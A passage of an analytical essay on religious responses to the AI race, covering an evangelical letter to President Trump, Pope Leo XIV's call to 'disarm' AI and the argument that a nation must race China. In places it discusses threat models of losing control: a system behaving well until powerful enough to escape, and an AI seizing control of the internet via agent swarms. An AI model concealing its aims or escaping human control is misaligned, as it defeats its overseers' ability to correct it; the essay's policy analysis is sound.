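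The two demands fit together best if winning means having the best tools. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up the search for new drugs without acting on its own, and a country could lead the world in such models while refusing to build a machine that might escape its control. The signers' examples are tools of this kind. But the leading companies train general models and apply them to medicine, software and much else, rather than building a separate tool for each job. A model that gets better at planning experiments is likely to get better at planning other things too. At some point a powerful tool becomes an autonomous machine, and the signers don't say how anyone would recognise that point or whose job it would be to look for it.

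If winning means reaching AGI first, the letter's demands can conflict. According to Perrigo, Trump has understood the race this way, so if he read "We must win", he would naturally take it as support for that goal. Strictly speaking, AGI only matches human experts, and the signers reject machines that surpass people, but the gap between matching and surpassing may be small. A machine that can do any expert's work can do AI research, and its owner could run thousands of copies to design a more capable successor. A country that meant to stop at AGI would have to stop when going further had become easiest.

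The letter's demands to win the race and keep control can conflict. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the company needs four months of work to be confident of controlling its next system before building it, it can do that work and still finish first. If the work takes a year, the company must either lose its lead or build a system it doesn't know how to control. The two demands are compatible only if the work on control takes less time than the lead, and nobody knows how long that work would take. A bigger lead helps, which is one reason to go faster, but not if the work takes ten years.

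In the year-long case, the letter gives the company no usable guidance, because "there is no alternative" implies going ahead and "not at any cost" implies stopping. The second phrase implies that losing would be better than winning in some circumstances, which the first seems to deny. Someone can believe both only by assuming that a safe way to win always exists.

That assumption is partly reasonable. Customers don't want systems that disobey them, so some work on control pays for itself, and a careless company could fall behind its competitors after an embarrassing failure. But these incentives only address failures that customers notice, and a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control would sell very well until then.

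The signers object to machines "that nobody knows how to control", so they could accept a smarter-than-human machine if somebody did know how to control it. On this reading, they are asking for the control problem to be solved first, and many AI safety researchers would agree with that order. This leaves open who decides that the problem has been solved. A company a few weeks ahead of its rivals has a strong incentive to persuade itself that its methods are good enough.

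An agreement with China would ease the conflict between winning the race and keeping control, because a company could stop for a year without falling behind if its rivals had stopped too. The signers could have asked for such an agreement and still wanted America to lead in medicine and everything else. Their only request about other people's AI is that the government keep "nefarious actors" from using it to harm the American way of life. Such a defence would do little to stop a foreign laboratory from building an uncontrollable machine by mistake.

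### Why so much depends on the president

The signers propose no law, test or treaty to determine when to stop, so the decision would fall to Trump. Their argument therefore depends more on the president's judgment than it would if they had proposed a rule. They support it with the lines about Providence, where they write that God has supplied a president who will judge well.

The council would advise him. Moore told The Christian Post that it should be non-partisan, independent of lobbyists and chosen on merit. He said its main goal should not be "economic or security dominance", and that it should ask what people ought to do rather than what they can do. The idea is attractive, but it fits poorly with Moore's hope, in the same interview, that America and its allies will dominate the age. He may have wanted the rest of the government to pursue dominance while the council worried about the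 consequences. If so, because the council could only give advice, it would lose most arguments.

Moore's fear of overreaction helps to explain why he asked for so little. He told The Christian Post that "bad, paranoid policy" had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years, and he doesn't want the same to happen to AI. The comparison only partly supports his position. Construction of new plants did nearly stop, partly because of cost, but existing reactors kept producing electricity. Every plant also needs a federal licence before it can operate, and the signers don't ask for a similar requirement for AI.

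Two days after the letter appeared, Moore sounded much more worried. Business Report quoted him as saying that the current risk was "way too high to be tolerable" and that "we have to reduce the risk to human beings". The usual response to an intolerable risk is to stop whatever is causing it until the risk comes down, but Moore and his fellow signers had told the president that they didn't want the AI revolution to slow.

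### Praise and access

Perrigo described the letter's language as "adulatory". One practical objection is that the praise drew attention away from the warning. Parks's headline begins with Trump receiving praise, and NewsBusters put Divine Providence in its headline, although it also listed the signers' requests. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted the letter to reach the press, instead quoted the line about uncontrollable machines in its summary and left out both Providence and the need to win the race (*One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!*, 2025). A Trump supporter and a campaigner against superintelligence could each have concluded that the signers were on their side.

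A Christian critic could also object that people who tell a ruler that God chose him make it harder for themselves to tell him later that he is wrong. The critic could cite the First Book of Kings, where about 400 prophets promise King Ahab that he will win a battle and one, Micaiah, tells him that he will lose. Ahab puts Micaiah in prison, goes to war and is killed.

The natural reply is that access needs a friendly tone. Perrigo reported that the White House AI team was full of advisers who dismissed the danger of losing control of AI. They would have thrown away a hostile letter, and the president didn't have to read any letter. In *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025), Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, says that some members of Congress, especially on the right, are "really guided by their faith" and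 that faith leaders have a real impact on them. Scientists who warn about AI can't easily get that kind of hearing. The signers' own allusion to Esther also supports the reply, since she gave the king two banquets before she told him what she wanted.

When Esther did speak, however, she asked for something definite and named the man responsible for the plot, while the signers only "suggest" a council. Other friends of the president have asked for more, and specifically enough that anyone can check whether he grants it. In May 2026, more than 60 loyal allies of Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

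Evangelicals may also need to flatter the president less than the reply assumes. Chow reports that white evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters, so a Republican president has to listen to their leaders whether or not they call him providential. He may listen more closely if he thinks they could become unhappy.

Access to a president can also make religious leaders appear to endorse him, as some Catholic bishops found. A dozen of them visited the White House on 22 October 2026, and photographs showed them gathered around Trump in the Oval Office. According to *Catholic bishops take heat for praying over Trump* (Wingfield, 2026), at least two later apologised for appearing to endorse the president and complained that the White House had manipulated the meeting. Moore and Rodriguez had more control over their message because they chose their own words. Their friendly tone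 is defensible as a way of getting a hearing, but they included very little in the letter that would have needed one.

### No council, but a task force

Trump had not set up the proposed council by early December 2026, as far as public reports show. He did appoint technology executives to another body, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he chose Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to help guide policy on AI and other technologies. *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council* adds Sergey Brin of Google and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, among 13 initial members of a council that will eventually have up to 24. David Sacks, its co-chair, says in Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory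 council* that the president wants to "keep the pedal to the metal on everything tech". The letter's signers had asked for people whose main motive is not commercial, but these executives run or founded some of the companies with the most to gain.

A private council on AI ethics comes closer to the signers' idea. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation in Washington, launched it in February 2026. *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity* (Gervasini, 2026) reports that an earlier presidential council inspired it and that it aims to make innovation serve human dignity. The new council can publish arguments, but it is not part of government.

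In June 2026 the administration began to carry out a new executive order on AI. Axios (2026) reported that the order focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on wider AI safety, and that it relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. At the end of September, executives of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

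The accord includes a little of what the signers wanted, since internal controls are meant to keep AI systems under human direction. But the accord is voluntary, so each company that signs it can decide for itself how much control is enough. The letter has the same weakness when a company's lead is too short for the safety work it needs to do.

A few days later, on 4 October 2026, Trump announced the government body most closely connected to the signers' request, a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), it will also coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. It had adopted its charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House's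 AI task force gets to work*).

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force. The other officials Trump named come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The signers wanted people of faith to sit on the council and help frame its questions. The task force lists religious organisations, alongside AI companies, among the groups for officials to consult, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Officials may still listen to them, and a minister with a good contact on the task force could achieve more than a member of an ignored council. There is no sign that the letter led to the task force, which came sixteen months later, after much other lobbying.

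The name "Super Intelligence Force" could also be confusing. Xinhua reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. So an official who speaks about American leadership in super intelligence may mean chatbots and medical software, which the signers support, or smarter-than-human machines, which they did not want the country to build unless somebody knew how to control them.

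Moore's own language became more critical of people in power. In May 2025 he told AFP, in an interview carried by Business Report, that it was dangerous for individuals to assume "godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else. On 26 May 2026 he spoke at the Athens summit on AI ethics as a vice chancellor of Pepperdine University. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (2026) quotes him complaining of "profit-motivated companies and politically motivated politicians". He said again that a small group was deciding for the rest of humanity, and that every religious tradition warns about people who behave like gods. He named no politician in these remarks. By then the Congress of Christian Leaders, which he had led when he wrote to Trump, had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose organisers ask for much more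 than an advisory council.

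## Pope Leo XIV's call to disarm AI

In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV calls for disarming AI, by which he means freeing it from competition for military, commercial and political dominance. His call came a year after American evangelicals told President Trump that the United States must win the AI race.

According to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*, Leo said at the launch on 25 May 2026 that conversations with leaders of the AI industry had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". He said he had heard "very troubling voices" warning of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. He discusses weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200, but his definition of disarming also covers companies that want to control a market and governments that want other countries to depend on them.

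### What Leo takes from *Rerum Novarum*

Leo XIV signed his encyclical on the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Leo XIII's encyclical of 1891. In it, Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists, but he also rejected the view, common among employers, that any wage is fair if both sides agree to it. He argued that a worker who accepts bad terms to avoid hunger has been forced to accept them.

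In paragraph 4 of the new encyclical, Leo XIV writes that "we cannot limit ourselves simply to repeating" his predecessor's teachings. Still, Leo XIII's argument about wages applies fairly well to the AI race. Executives at AI companies often say they would like to go more slowly but their rivals leave them no choice. If they are right, they are not acting freely in Leo XIII's sense, and somebody outside the market has to change the conditions, as legislators did when they limited working hours. However, the executives are under less pressure than workers who need their wages to eat, because they won't go hungry if they finish second.

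### Babel and Nehemiah's Jerusalem

Leo takes his images of bad and good building from the Bible. In Genesis 11, people who all speak one language start building a city and a tower that will reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. Nothing in the story suggests that the tower was badly engineered. Babel therefore suits his criticism of the AI race, because his complaint about competition for dominance would still apply if the technology worked perfectly.

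Nehemiah was a Jewish official at the Persian court in the fifth century BC who got the king's permission to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. He inspected the damage at night before he told anyone his plan. Then he divided the work, and many families repaired the stretch in front of their own house. Partway through, poor families complained that rich lenders had taken their fields and were forcing their children into slavery. Nehemiah made the lenders give the property back. Following this model with AI would mean spreading the work and the responsibility widely, and dealing with injustice during the project instead of after it.

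Parts of Nehemiah's story fit awkwardly with Leo's call for disarmament. Nehemiah's neighbours were threatening to attack, so some of his builders worked with one hand and held a weapon in the other. The builders finished the wall in 52 days. An official in Washington could read the story as advice to build fast and stay armed. Leo's use of it is still fair, because Nehemiah wanted the wall to protect Jerusalem, not to give it power over other cities.

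### Why AI is neither an ordinary machine nor neutral

In paragraph 98, Leo describes AI as "cultivated" more than built, and many AI researchers describe their work similarly. A programmer who builds payroll software writes each rule and can find the line that causes a mistake. The makers of a large language model write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs. Nobody writes the rules that result, and researchers can only partly decipher them. The makers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

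In paragraph 99, Leo discusses what AI lacks. He returned to the difference between people and machines on 30 October 2026, when he gave a group of AI scientists five considerations for the technology's future. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* gives the second as "machines are tools, not persons". Leo can hold this view and still describe AI as cultivated if "tool" refers to moral standing and not predictability. The two ideas seem to conflict because a tool such as a hammer doesn't develop abilities that its maker never planned. But a farmer who breeds a bull and lets it loose has to pay for the damage, even if nobody could have predicted it. Similarly, people who cultivate something they don't fully understand can't blame the thing itself, and they have more reason to be careful.

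In the same address, Leo concluded from this that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". Delaware's officials expect their proposed AI-run companies to have the opposite effect.

In paragraph 104 Leo denies that AI is morally neutral. The effects of a kitchen knife depend mostly on how someone uses it, but AI developers make choices that affect people before anyone uses the system, when they decide what data to train on and which outputs to reward. If a bank trains a lending model only to avoid defaults, the model will probably turn down many careful borrowers from poor districts, however kind the manager who uses it. *Pope Leo XIV on AI’s new ‘form of domination’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Leo made a similar complaint in August 2026, saying that algorithms already exercise "a subtle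 form of domination" over who gets seen and heard.

In practice, Leo's denial that AI is neutral lets governments refuse some applications altogether because of what they are designed to do. If AI were neutral, governments would only need to punish people who misused it. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) includes a long extract from the October address, which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, heard in person. In it, Leo says that people have a responsibility to guide, change and, "when necessary, reject" applications of AI, referring back to paragraphs 97 and 104.

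### A slower pace, and whose values

Leo argues for a slower pace in paragraph 106. The account of cultivation in paragraph 98 supports his argument, because developers who can learn what they have made only by testing it need time to test. Legislators need even more time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of general-purpose model that the original proposal had hardly considered.

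Going slowly also does harm. If AI finds a treatment in 2030 that it would have found in 2028, patients will die in the meantime. Leo's October address includes something like a rule for weighing such harm. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an "exceptionally powerful" one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Following this rule would reduce the harm from delay, though not eliminate it, because the rule gives no reason to hold back medical tools that are both powerful and reliable. It would mostly slow general systems that can act on their own.

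Many AI safety researchers would agree with Leo about pace, but would add that the extra time is for solving alignment. In paragraph 107 Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. He can accept that alignment is necessary, because his argument applies even if the researchers succeed and a system reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it. The staff of a handful of companies already decide how a chatbot should answer a teenager who asks about suicide or a voter who asks about a war. Better alignment would make chatbots follow these decisions more reliably with hundreds of millions of users, few of whom had any part in making them.

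The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Leo that people like himself should not decide the future of AI on their own.

It is harder to say who should choose instead. A secular democrat can answer that the public should, and that the values are legitimate if enough people vote for them. A pope can't quite say this, because the Catholic Church teaches that some things are wrong however many people approve of them. Leo can still prefer that many people choose rather than a few, as a protection against abuse. A company that has to persuade parliaments, unions and churches will find it harder to pass off its own interests as human values, even if parliaments are sometimes wrong. Paragraphs 69 to 72, on subsidiarity, deal with the level at which people should make such decisions.

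### How disarming differs from regulating, pausing or rejecting AI

Regulation can leave a race for dominance in place. A government could require strict safety tests for every chatbot and still spend billions on getting ahead of its rivals. Leo wants regulation, but disarming, as he defines it, concerns what the competitors are trying to achieve, and rules about their conduct are only a means to it.

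A pause stops the work for a time without necessarily changing anyone's aims. The United States and China could both stop training new models for six months and use the time to buy chips for the next round, which would not be disarmament. AI research could also advance quickly and still count as disarmed if states ran it like the European physics laboratory CERN. Since 1954, CERN has done ambitious research under a convention that excludes work for military requirements and obliges it to make its results available.

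Leo is ready to reject particular uses of AI, but he does not plan to give it up altogether. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports that he said the Vatican set up its AI commission partly to coordinate the use of AI within Vatican City. A hospital taking the same approach could keep AI that reads X-rays and refuse AI that decides which patients are too expensive to treat.

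### What a government or laboratory would have to do

When the encyclical was launched, PBS News reported that experts expected it to become a benchmark. A benchmark must allow people to tell compliance from failure. This is difficult with disarming because its definition depends on what people are competing for, and motives are harder to inspect than warheads.

A laboratory can test whether competition is affecting a decision by asking whether it would decide the same way without rivals. A company that cuts two months of safety testing because a competitor is about to launch a model fails, because it would have finished the tests if it had no rivals. A company that releases a diagnostic tool early because patients need it could pass, since they would need it even if the company had no competitors. The test's weakness is that the company judges itself, and any large laboratory can give a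 generous motive for a launch date.

Outsiders can learn more from how a company responds to limits that would bind everyone. An executive who is racing only because others are should welcome a rule that slows them all equally, so one who pays lobbyists to defeat it is probably seeking dominance. Leo seems to pay attention to this kind of evidence. Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo brought up a news story from that day about Nvidia introducing guardrails into AI, and noted that the chip company had previously resisted outside regulation.

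A government that wanted to comply would have to start with its declared aims. Trump set up his Super Intelligence Force partly to keep the United States in the lead, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 110 even if everything the force does is harmless. A government would also have to accept the limits it wants for its rivals and let someone check that it was keeping to them. It could still defend itself, but a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in other people's, so rivals would want more than an assurance that the purpose was defensive.

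A rich country would also have to consider countries that aren't in the race. Gioino reports Leo's warning that AI could become a form of "economic colonialism" and widen the gap between wealthy and poor nations. Even if American companies won the commercial race fairly, with no weapon or accident involved, a poor country might still have to run its schools and hospitals on systems it could neither inspect nor replace. A government that intends its companies to have that position is seeking commercial and political dominance in Leo's sense. To disarm, it would have to give such countries some real say over the systems they depend on, and so give up part of that dominance.

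### Leo's remarks on AI, and whether he wants a pause

Leo has worried about AI since he became pope, at first about its effects on the people who use it rather than the race between nations. In a 2025 interview for a biography, he said somebody had asked his permission to create an artificial pope that would give people personal audiences on a website. He refused, according to USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*. On 5 December 2025 he told a conference that AI raised serious concerns about people's openness to truth and beauty and their capacity for wonder, according to Inside the Vatican's *Letter #100, 2025, Friday, December 5* (2025).

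By the following spring Leo was also warning that AI could fuel "polarization, conflict, fear and violence", according to Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026), published two days before he signed the encyclical. In August 2026, in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, he told the politicians that their theme, human dignity and AI, was one of the defining questions of the age. A week later he told a group concerned with public administration that it was a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", as quoted in Hale's *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments* (2026).

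In September, the idea of a slowdown became a mainstream political issue. Winfield reports that several AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for one so that safety measures could catch up. Amodei had warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. Trump called the fear of AI going rogue a "hoax". Christian (2026) reports in *Experts* that two Catholic experts on AI thought the industry's calls were worth heeding.

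On 28 September, on the flight home from France, journalists asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent a catastrophe. He answered that this was a problem "we need to sit down and talk about", and that the experts' concerns were not "fake news". He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to look together at what was already happening and what might follow. He also said he was not in panic mode and slept at night. In the answers that Winfield and The Dialog quote, he didn't ask either country to pause.

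Catholic journalists had already noticed that Leo might be a natural ally of people who wanted an AI pause. Two weeks before the flight, *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (Wysocki, 2026) argued that he had been talking about a pause long before the September uproar. Winfield describes the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and a slowdown. In paragraph 106, Leo argues for a slower pace, which doesn't necessarily mean stopping. A pause is one way to slow down, so a Catholic who accepts the paragraph can reasonably support one. She can also support longer tests or fewer launches, and if she quotes the pope in a campaign, she shouldn't claim that he requires the option she prefers.

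Leo gave the scientists five considerations in October, none of which was a call for a pause. In the first, he criticised people who see AI merely as "a race to be won" because they may look only at the finish line and forget whoever is left behind. In the fifth, he said that people already know many of the right ethical principles and now need institutions to apply them, above all effective international ones. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he called this the most urgent challenge. A lasting pause would also need such institutions to decide when it starts and ends and to detect cheating. Leo also repeated that AI must be "disarmed". Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) reports that he urged governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous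 weapons.

### Loss of control and superintelligence

People use "loss of control" to mean two things. In one, a system escapes its makers and nobody can stop it. In the other, people hand over one decision after another until no human is really in charge, even though every machine is working as designed.

Leo has mostly described the danger of people losing their say in decisions, rather than that of AI destroying humanity. In July 2026 he sent a message to a United Nations summit on AI, signed on his behalf by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State. The message, quoted in The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, said he was driven to write the encyclical partly by accounts of possible misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". In August he complained about decisions entrusted to machines. On the September flight he mentioned both dangers,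 saying the Vatican was looking for ways to ensure that AI never reaches a point where it "could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He was "relatively optimistic" that this was possible.

The encyclical gives readers some reason to fear that an AI could escape human control, because people who cultivate a system can't be sure what they will get. The slower pace it argues for would give them more time to find out. But disarming, as Leo defines it in paragraph 110, does not limit how capable a machine may become. His definition does not single out superintelligence, and it includes nothing like the two conditions, proof of safety and public consent, that campaigners would require before lifting their proposed ban.

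If the United States and China pooled their laboratories, renounced military uses, shared the profits with poor countries and built a superintelligence together, they would have disarmed AI by ending their competition for dominance. But they could still lose control of the superintelligence. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control such a system would therefore consider disarmament too weak a remedy.

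The best reply is that competition is a large part of the danger. A laboratory with no rivals can take as long as it needs to work on safety. Disarming would not solve the control problem, but it would remove the main excuse for not trying to solve it. Leo's preference for reliable systems over powerful and unpredictable ones also helps, since it would count against the joint American and Chinese machine even if its purpose were peaceful. However, a government could fully agree with Leo and keep building, because he states a preference rather than a prohibition.

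People who fear a catastrophe have still welcomed Leo's words. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, took part in the October meeting, which his institute organised with the Pontifical Academy for Life. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports his praise. Marcus endorsed all five of Leo's considerations and called him by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders. The campaign group PauseAI used the pope's slogan in the title of its article *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo*. The article complains that a handful of companies are building dangerous systems without democratic consent, and describes PauseAI's role as helping citizens to demand a pause. Leo objects to much the same concentration of power, but the pause proposed in that article is PauseAI's remedy.

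### Is it the pope's business?

The Trump administration first responded by questioning Leo's competence. America Magazine (2026) reported that Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, told Fox Business he hadn't known "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's role. The Arms Control Association notes that some people in Silicon Valley also want the pope to keep to religious matters. It answers that Leo is a mathematician and leads the world's largest nongovernmental educational network, with more than 1,400 universities.

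This reply concedes too much to the objection. Burgum would have a point if Leo's case depended on predicting what AI will do, since a mathematics degree doesn't qualify anyone to do that. But the question in paragraph 107, whether a few people should choose the values for everyone else, isn't a technical one. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Chris Olah of Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that computer scientists alone can't determine the ethical boundaries of AI. Leo does rely on some technical claims, as in his account of cultivation, but these are close to what the engineers say themselves.

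### Is disarming too vague?

A more serious problem is that the call to disarm is vague. Almost any government could say that it seeks security and not dominance, and almost any company could say that it only wants to serve its customers, so nearly all of them could claim to be disarmed already and change nothing. Leo himself describes Catholic social teaching as offering "concrete guidelines for action" as well as principles, so it's fair to ask for such guidelines here.

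The history of *Rerum Novarum* suggests that a papal principle can be precise enough to guide legislators once somebody does the detailed work. Leo XIII wrote that a wage should be enough to support a worker who lives modestly, but he gave no figure. John A. Ryan, an American priest, worked out the principle in his 1906 book *A Living Wage* and then drafted a minimum wage law that Minnesota passed in 1913. The law came 22 years after the encyclical, however, and Amodei was talking about six to twelve months. Leo XIV demanded institutions only five months after his own encyclical appeared, which suggests he knows the detailed work is urgent.

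### Is it unfair to markets?

An economist could object that competition makes AI cheap and useful, and that it keeps any one company from becoming too powerful, which Leo also wants in paragraph 107. If the leading laboratories stopped competing and agreed on common launch dates, customers would have fewer choices, and the agreement might break competition law. A call to end the race, if followed carelessly, could leave a small group to choose AI's values unchallenged, which is what Leo fears.

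But Leo is criticizing competition for dominance, which competition law already distinguishes from ordinary business. American courts allow a company to grow large by making a better product, but punish one that gets or keeps a monopoly by shutting others out. A firm that sells a better translation program can therefore still count as disarmed in Leo's sense. The objection does show that companies can't safely disarm by private agreement, because an agreement to slow down could become a cartel. They need a public authority to set the limits.

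The distinction is less helpful at the frontier, where investors have put enormous sums into a few AI companies in the hope that one or two will end up with most of the market. For these companies, ordinary commercial success and dominance may be nearly the same aim, and a rule that prevented dominance would also remove some of the reason to invest. Leo would presumably accept that, but the investors would be right to say that he is asking them to bear the loss.

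### Would anyone listen?

Matthew Sanders runs Longbeard, a company that makes AI products for the Catholic Church, including a chatbot called Magisterium AI. In 2025, before the encyclical, he told Religion News Service that a pope who called for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time". He thought AI development would not pause, mainly for geopolitical reasons. He said people needed leadership from the pope, not fear.

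He was partly wrong about the companies, since some were asking for a slowdown a year later, but he may still be right about governments. A company can tell its shareholders that the law made it slow down, but the United States and China have no law above them, and each can cite the other as its reason for hurrying. Leo discusses this rivalry in paragraphs 185 to 188 and 204 to 205, where he disputes the claim that realism leaves a nation no choice.

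## Must a nation race? The argument and the religious replies

People who want their country to win the AI race seldom set out their reasons in full. Pieced together from what several of them have said, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI.
2. Whoever leads will gain power that lasts.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for freedom, including religious freedom, than an American one.
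4. If the United States slows down, it hands China the lead.
5. So it would be wrong for the United States to slow down.

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, came close to making the whole argument in one answer to Ross Douthat of The New York Times. The interview appeared on 21 May 2025, the day the evangelicals sent their letter to President Trump. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, and asked whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China carried on. He put this as a question, though many people who repeat the argument treat the answer as obvious.

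### Will somebody build it anyway?

Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes "a collective fatalism in the industry", the belief that if a technology is possible, someone will invent it sooner or later. Matthew Sanders, who makes AI products for the Catholic Church, similarly said that a pope who called for a halt would be wasting his time. The evangelicals who signed the 2025 letter to Trump on the Future of Life Institute page also assume this. They tell him that nothing matters more than "managing the Age of Intelligence", which presumes that the age has arrived and only its management is in doubt.

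The argument's weak point is the phrase "sooner or later", because a machine that somebody will build in 2060 gives nobody a reason to hurry in 2026. Martin explains that AI executives who believe the machine is inevitable can still ask for a slower pace, as several did in September 2026, because a delay could give people time to get safeguards right. An indefinite pause makes little sense on their view.

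People have also left some possible things undone. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, although the techniques have improved greatly. But cloning a person would bring little money or power, whereas AI could bring plenty of both.

Only a few developers could be that "somebody", because the most capable models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, a fraction of what American firms control. Chris Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed, isn't neutral, since he sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI guardrails. The figure also leaves out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Still, if it is roughly right, the most likely "somebody"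 is an American company, which the American government can regulate.

### Would the leader stay in front?

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). In Executive Order 14179, of January 2025, he promised to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI". Johnnie Moore, who helped write the evangelical letter, hoped that America and its allies would dominate the new age.

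The history of the industrial revolution weakens the argument that the leading nation's power will last. Britain led it, but by the early twentieth century the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in most heavy industry. The United States also lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years.

Superintelligence might be different, because a machine that could design its own successors might extend its owner's lead every month until nobody could catch up. But its owner would also be least likely to control such a machine, since it would keep changing in ways its makers hadn't planned. The premise that the winner will keep its power is therefore most plausible for the kind of AI that the evangelical signers told Trump not to build. With the AI they want, such as tools that help to cure diseases, rivals can usually copy a good idea within a few years. An evangelical who accepts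 the letter's limit has much less reason to believe the premise.

Pope Leo XIV replies that nobody should want that kind of power, which is the point of his call to disarm AI. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, a draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Marianna Richardson (2026) makes a milder version of the same point about the executive order. Richardson agrees with the order's emphasis on human flourishing but objects that it promises a brighter future to "all Americans", writing that "the scope should encompass the world, not just the United States."

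An official could answer that governments owe more to their own citizens, as parents owe more to their own children, and most Christian ethicists would accept that. But parents who may feed their own children first still may not take charge of everyone else's, and lasting dominance is closer to taking charge. The duty to citizens justifies a government in preventing other countries from dominating it. It would justify dominating them only if doing so first were the only way to avoid being dominated.

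### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Moore has more reason than most to think so. He served on the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, and in 2021 Beijing barred him and his family from entering China. China's record also supports the premise. In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs are Muslims, police have used a data system to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the system's mobile app in 2019 and found that officers were to report residents who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". More capable AI would make such policing cheaper and harder to escape.

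None of the main religious statements on AI defends Beijing. A believer who wants to slow the race can accept the third premise and still object that it compares only two outcomes. If a laboratory builds a system that nobody can control, a church in Tennessee and a mosque in Kashgar face the same danger whichever country built it. The argument for racing holds only if the danger of a Chinese lead is greater than the added danger of losing control, and the third premise leaves out the second danger.

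Hyams adds that since 2021 China has introduced some of the world's tightest AI controls, including rules to protect children and limits on deepfakes. He reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule and needs more control. Hyams offers this as reassurance, and it is partly reassuring, since a government afraid of losing control has a motive to agree to limits. A Chinese Christian might find it less reassuring, because the minister wants to control AI for the same reason the party wants to control churches.

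The premise also assumes that American leadership is safe for freedom, which depends on who uses the technology. A system that can watch every worshipper in Xinjiang can do the same in Minneapolis if a future administration wants it to. American courts, elections and newspapers make this less likely, but a government with a lasting and unchallengeable lead would have less to fear from them.

### Does slowing down hand over the lead?

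Hyams calls the claim that any slowdown would surrender the race to China a "self-serving con". He argues, in part, that the administration wouldn't have reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China if it believed its own warnings. That is a good point about the administration's consistency, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because officials can hold a true belief and still act foolishly.

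His argument from distillation is better. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese firms make much of their progress by distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Hyams attributes much but not all of their innovation to distillation. So an American slowdown would probably shrink the lead by less than the length of the delay, but a long halt by America alone could still eliminate it.

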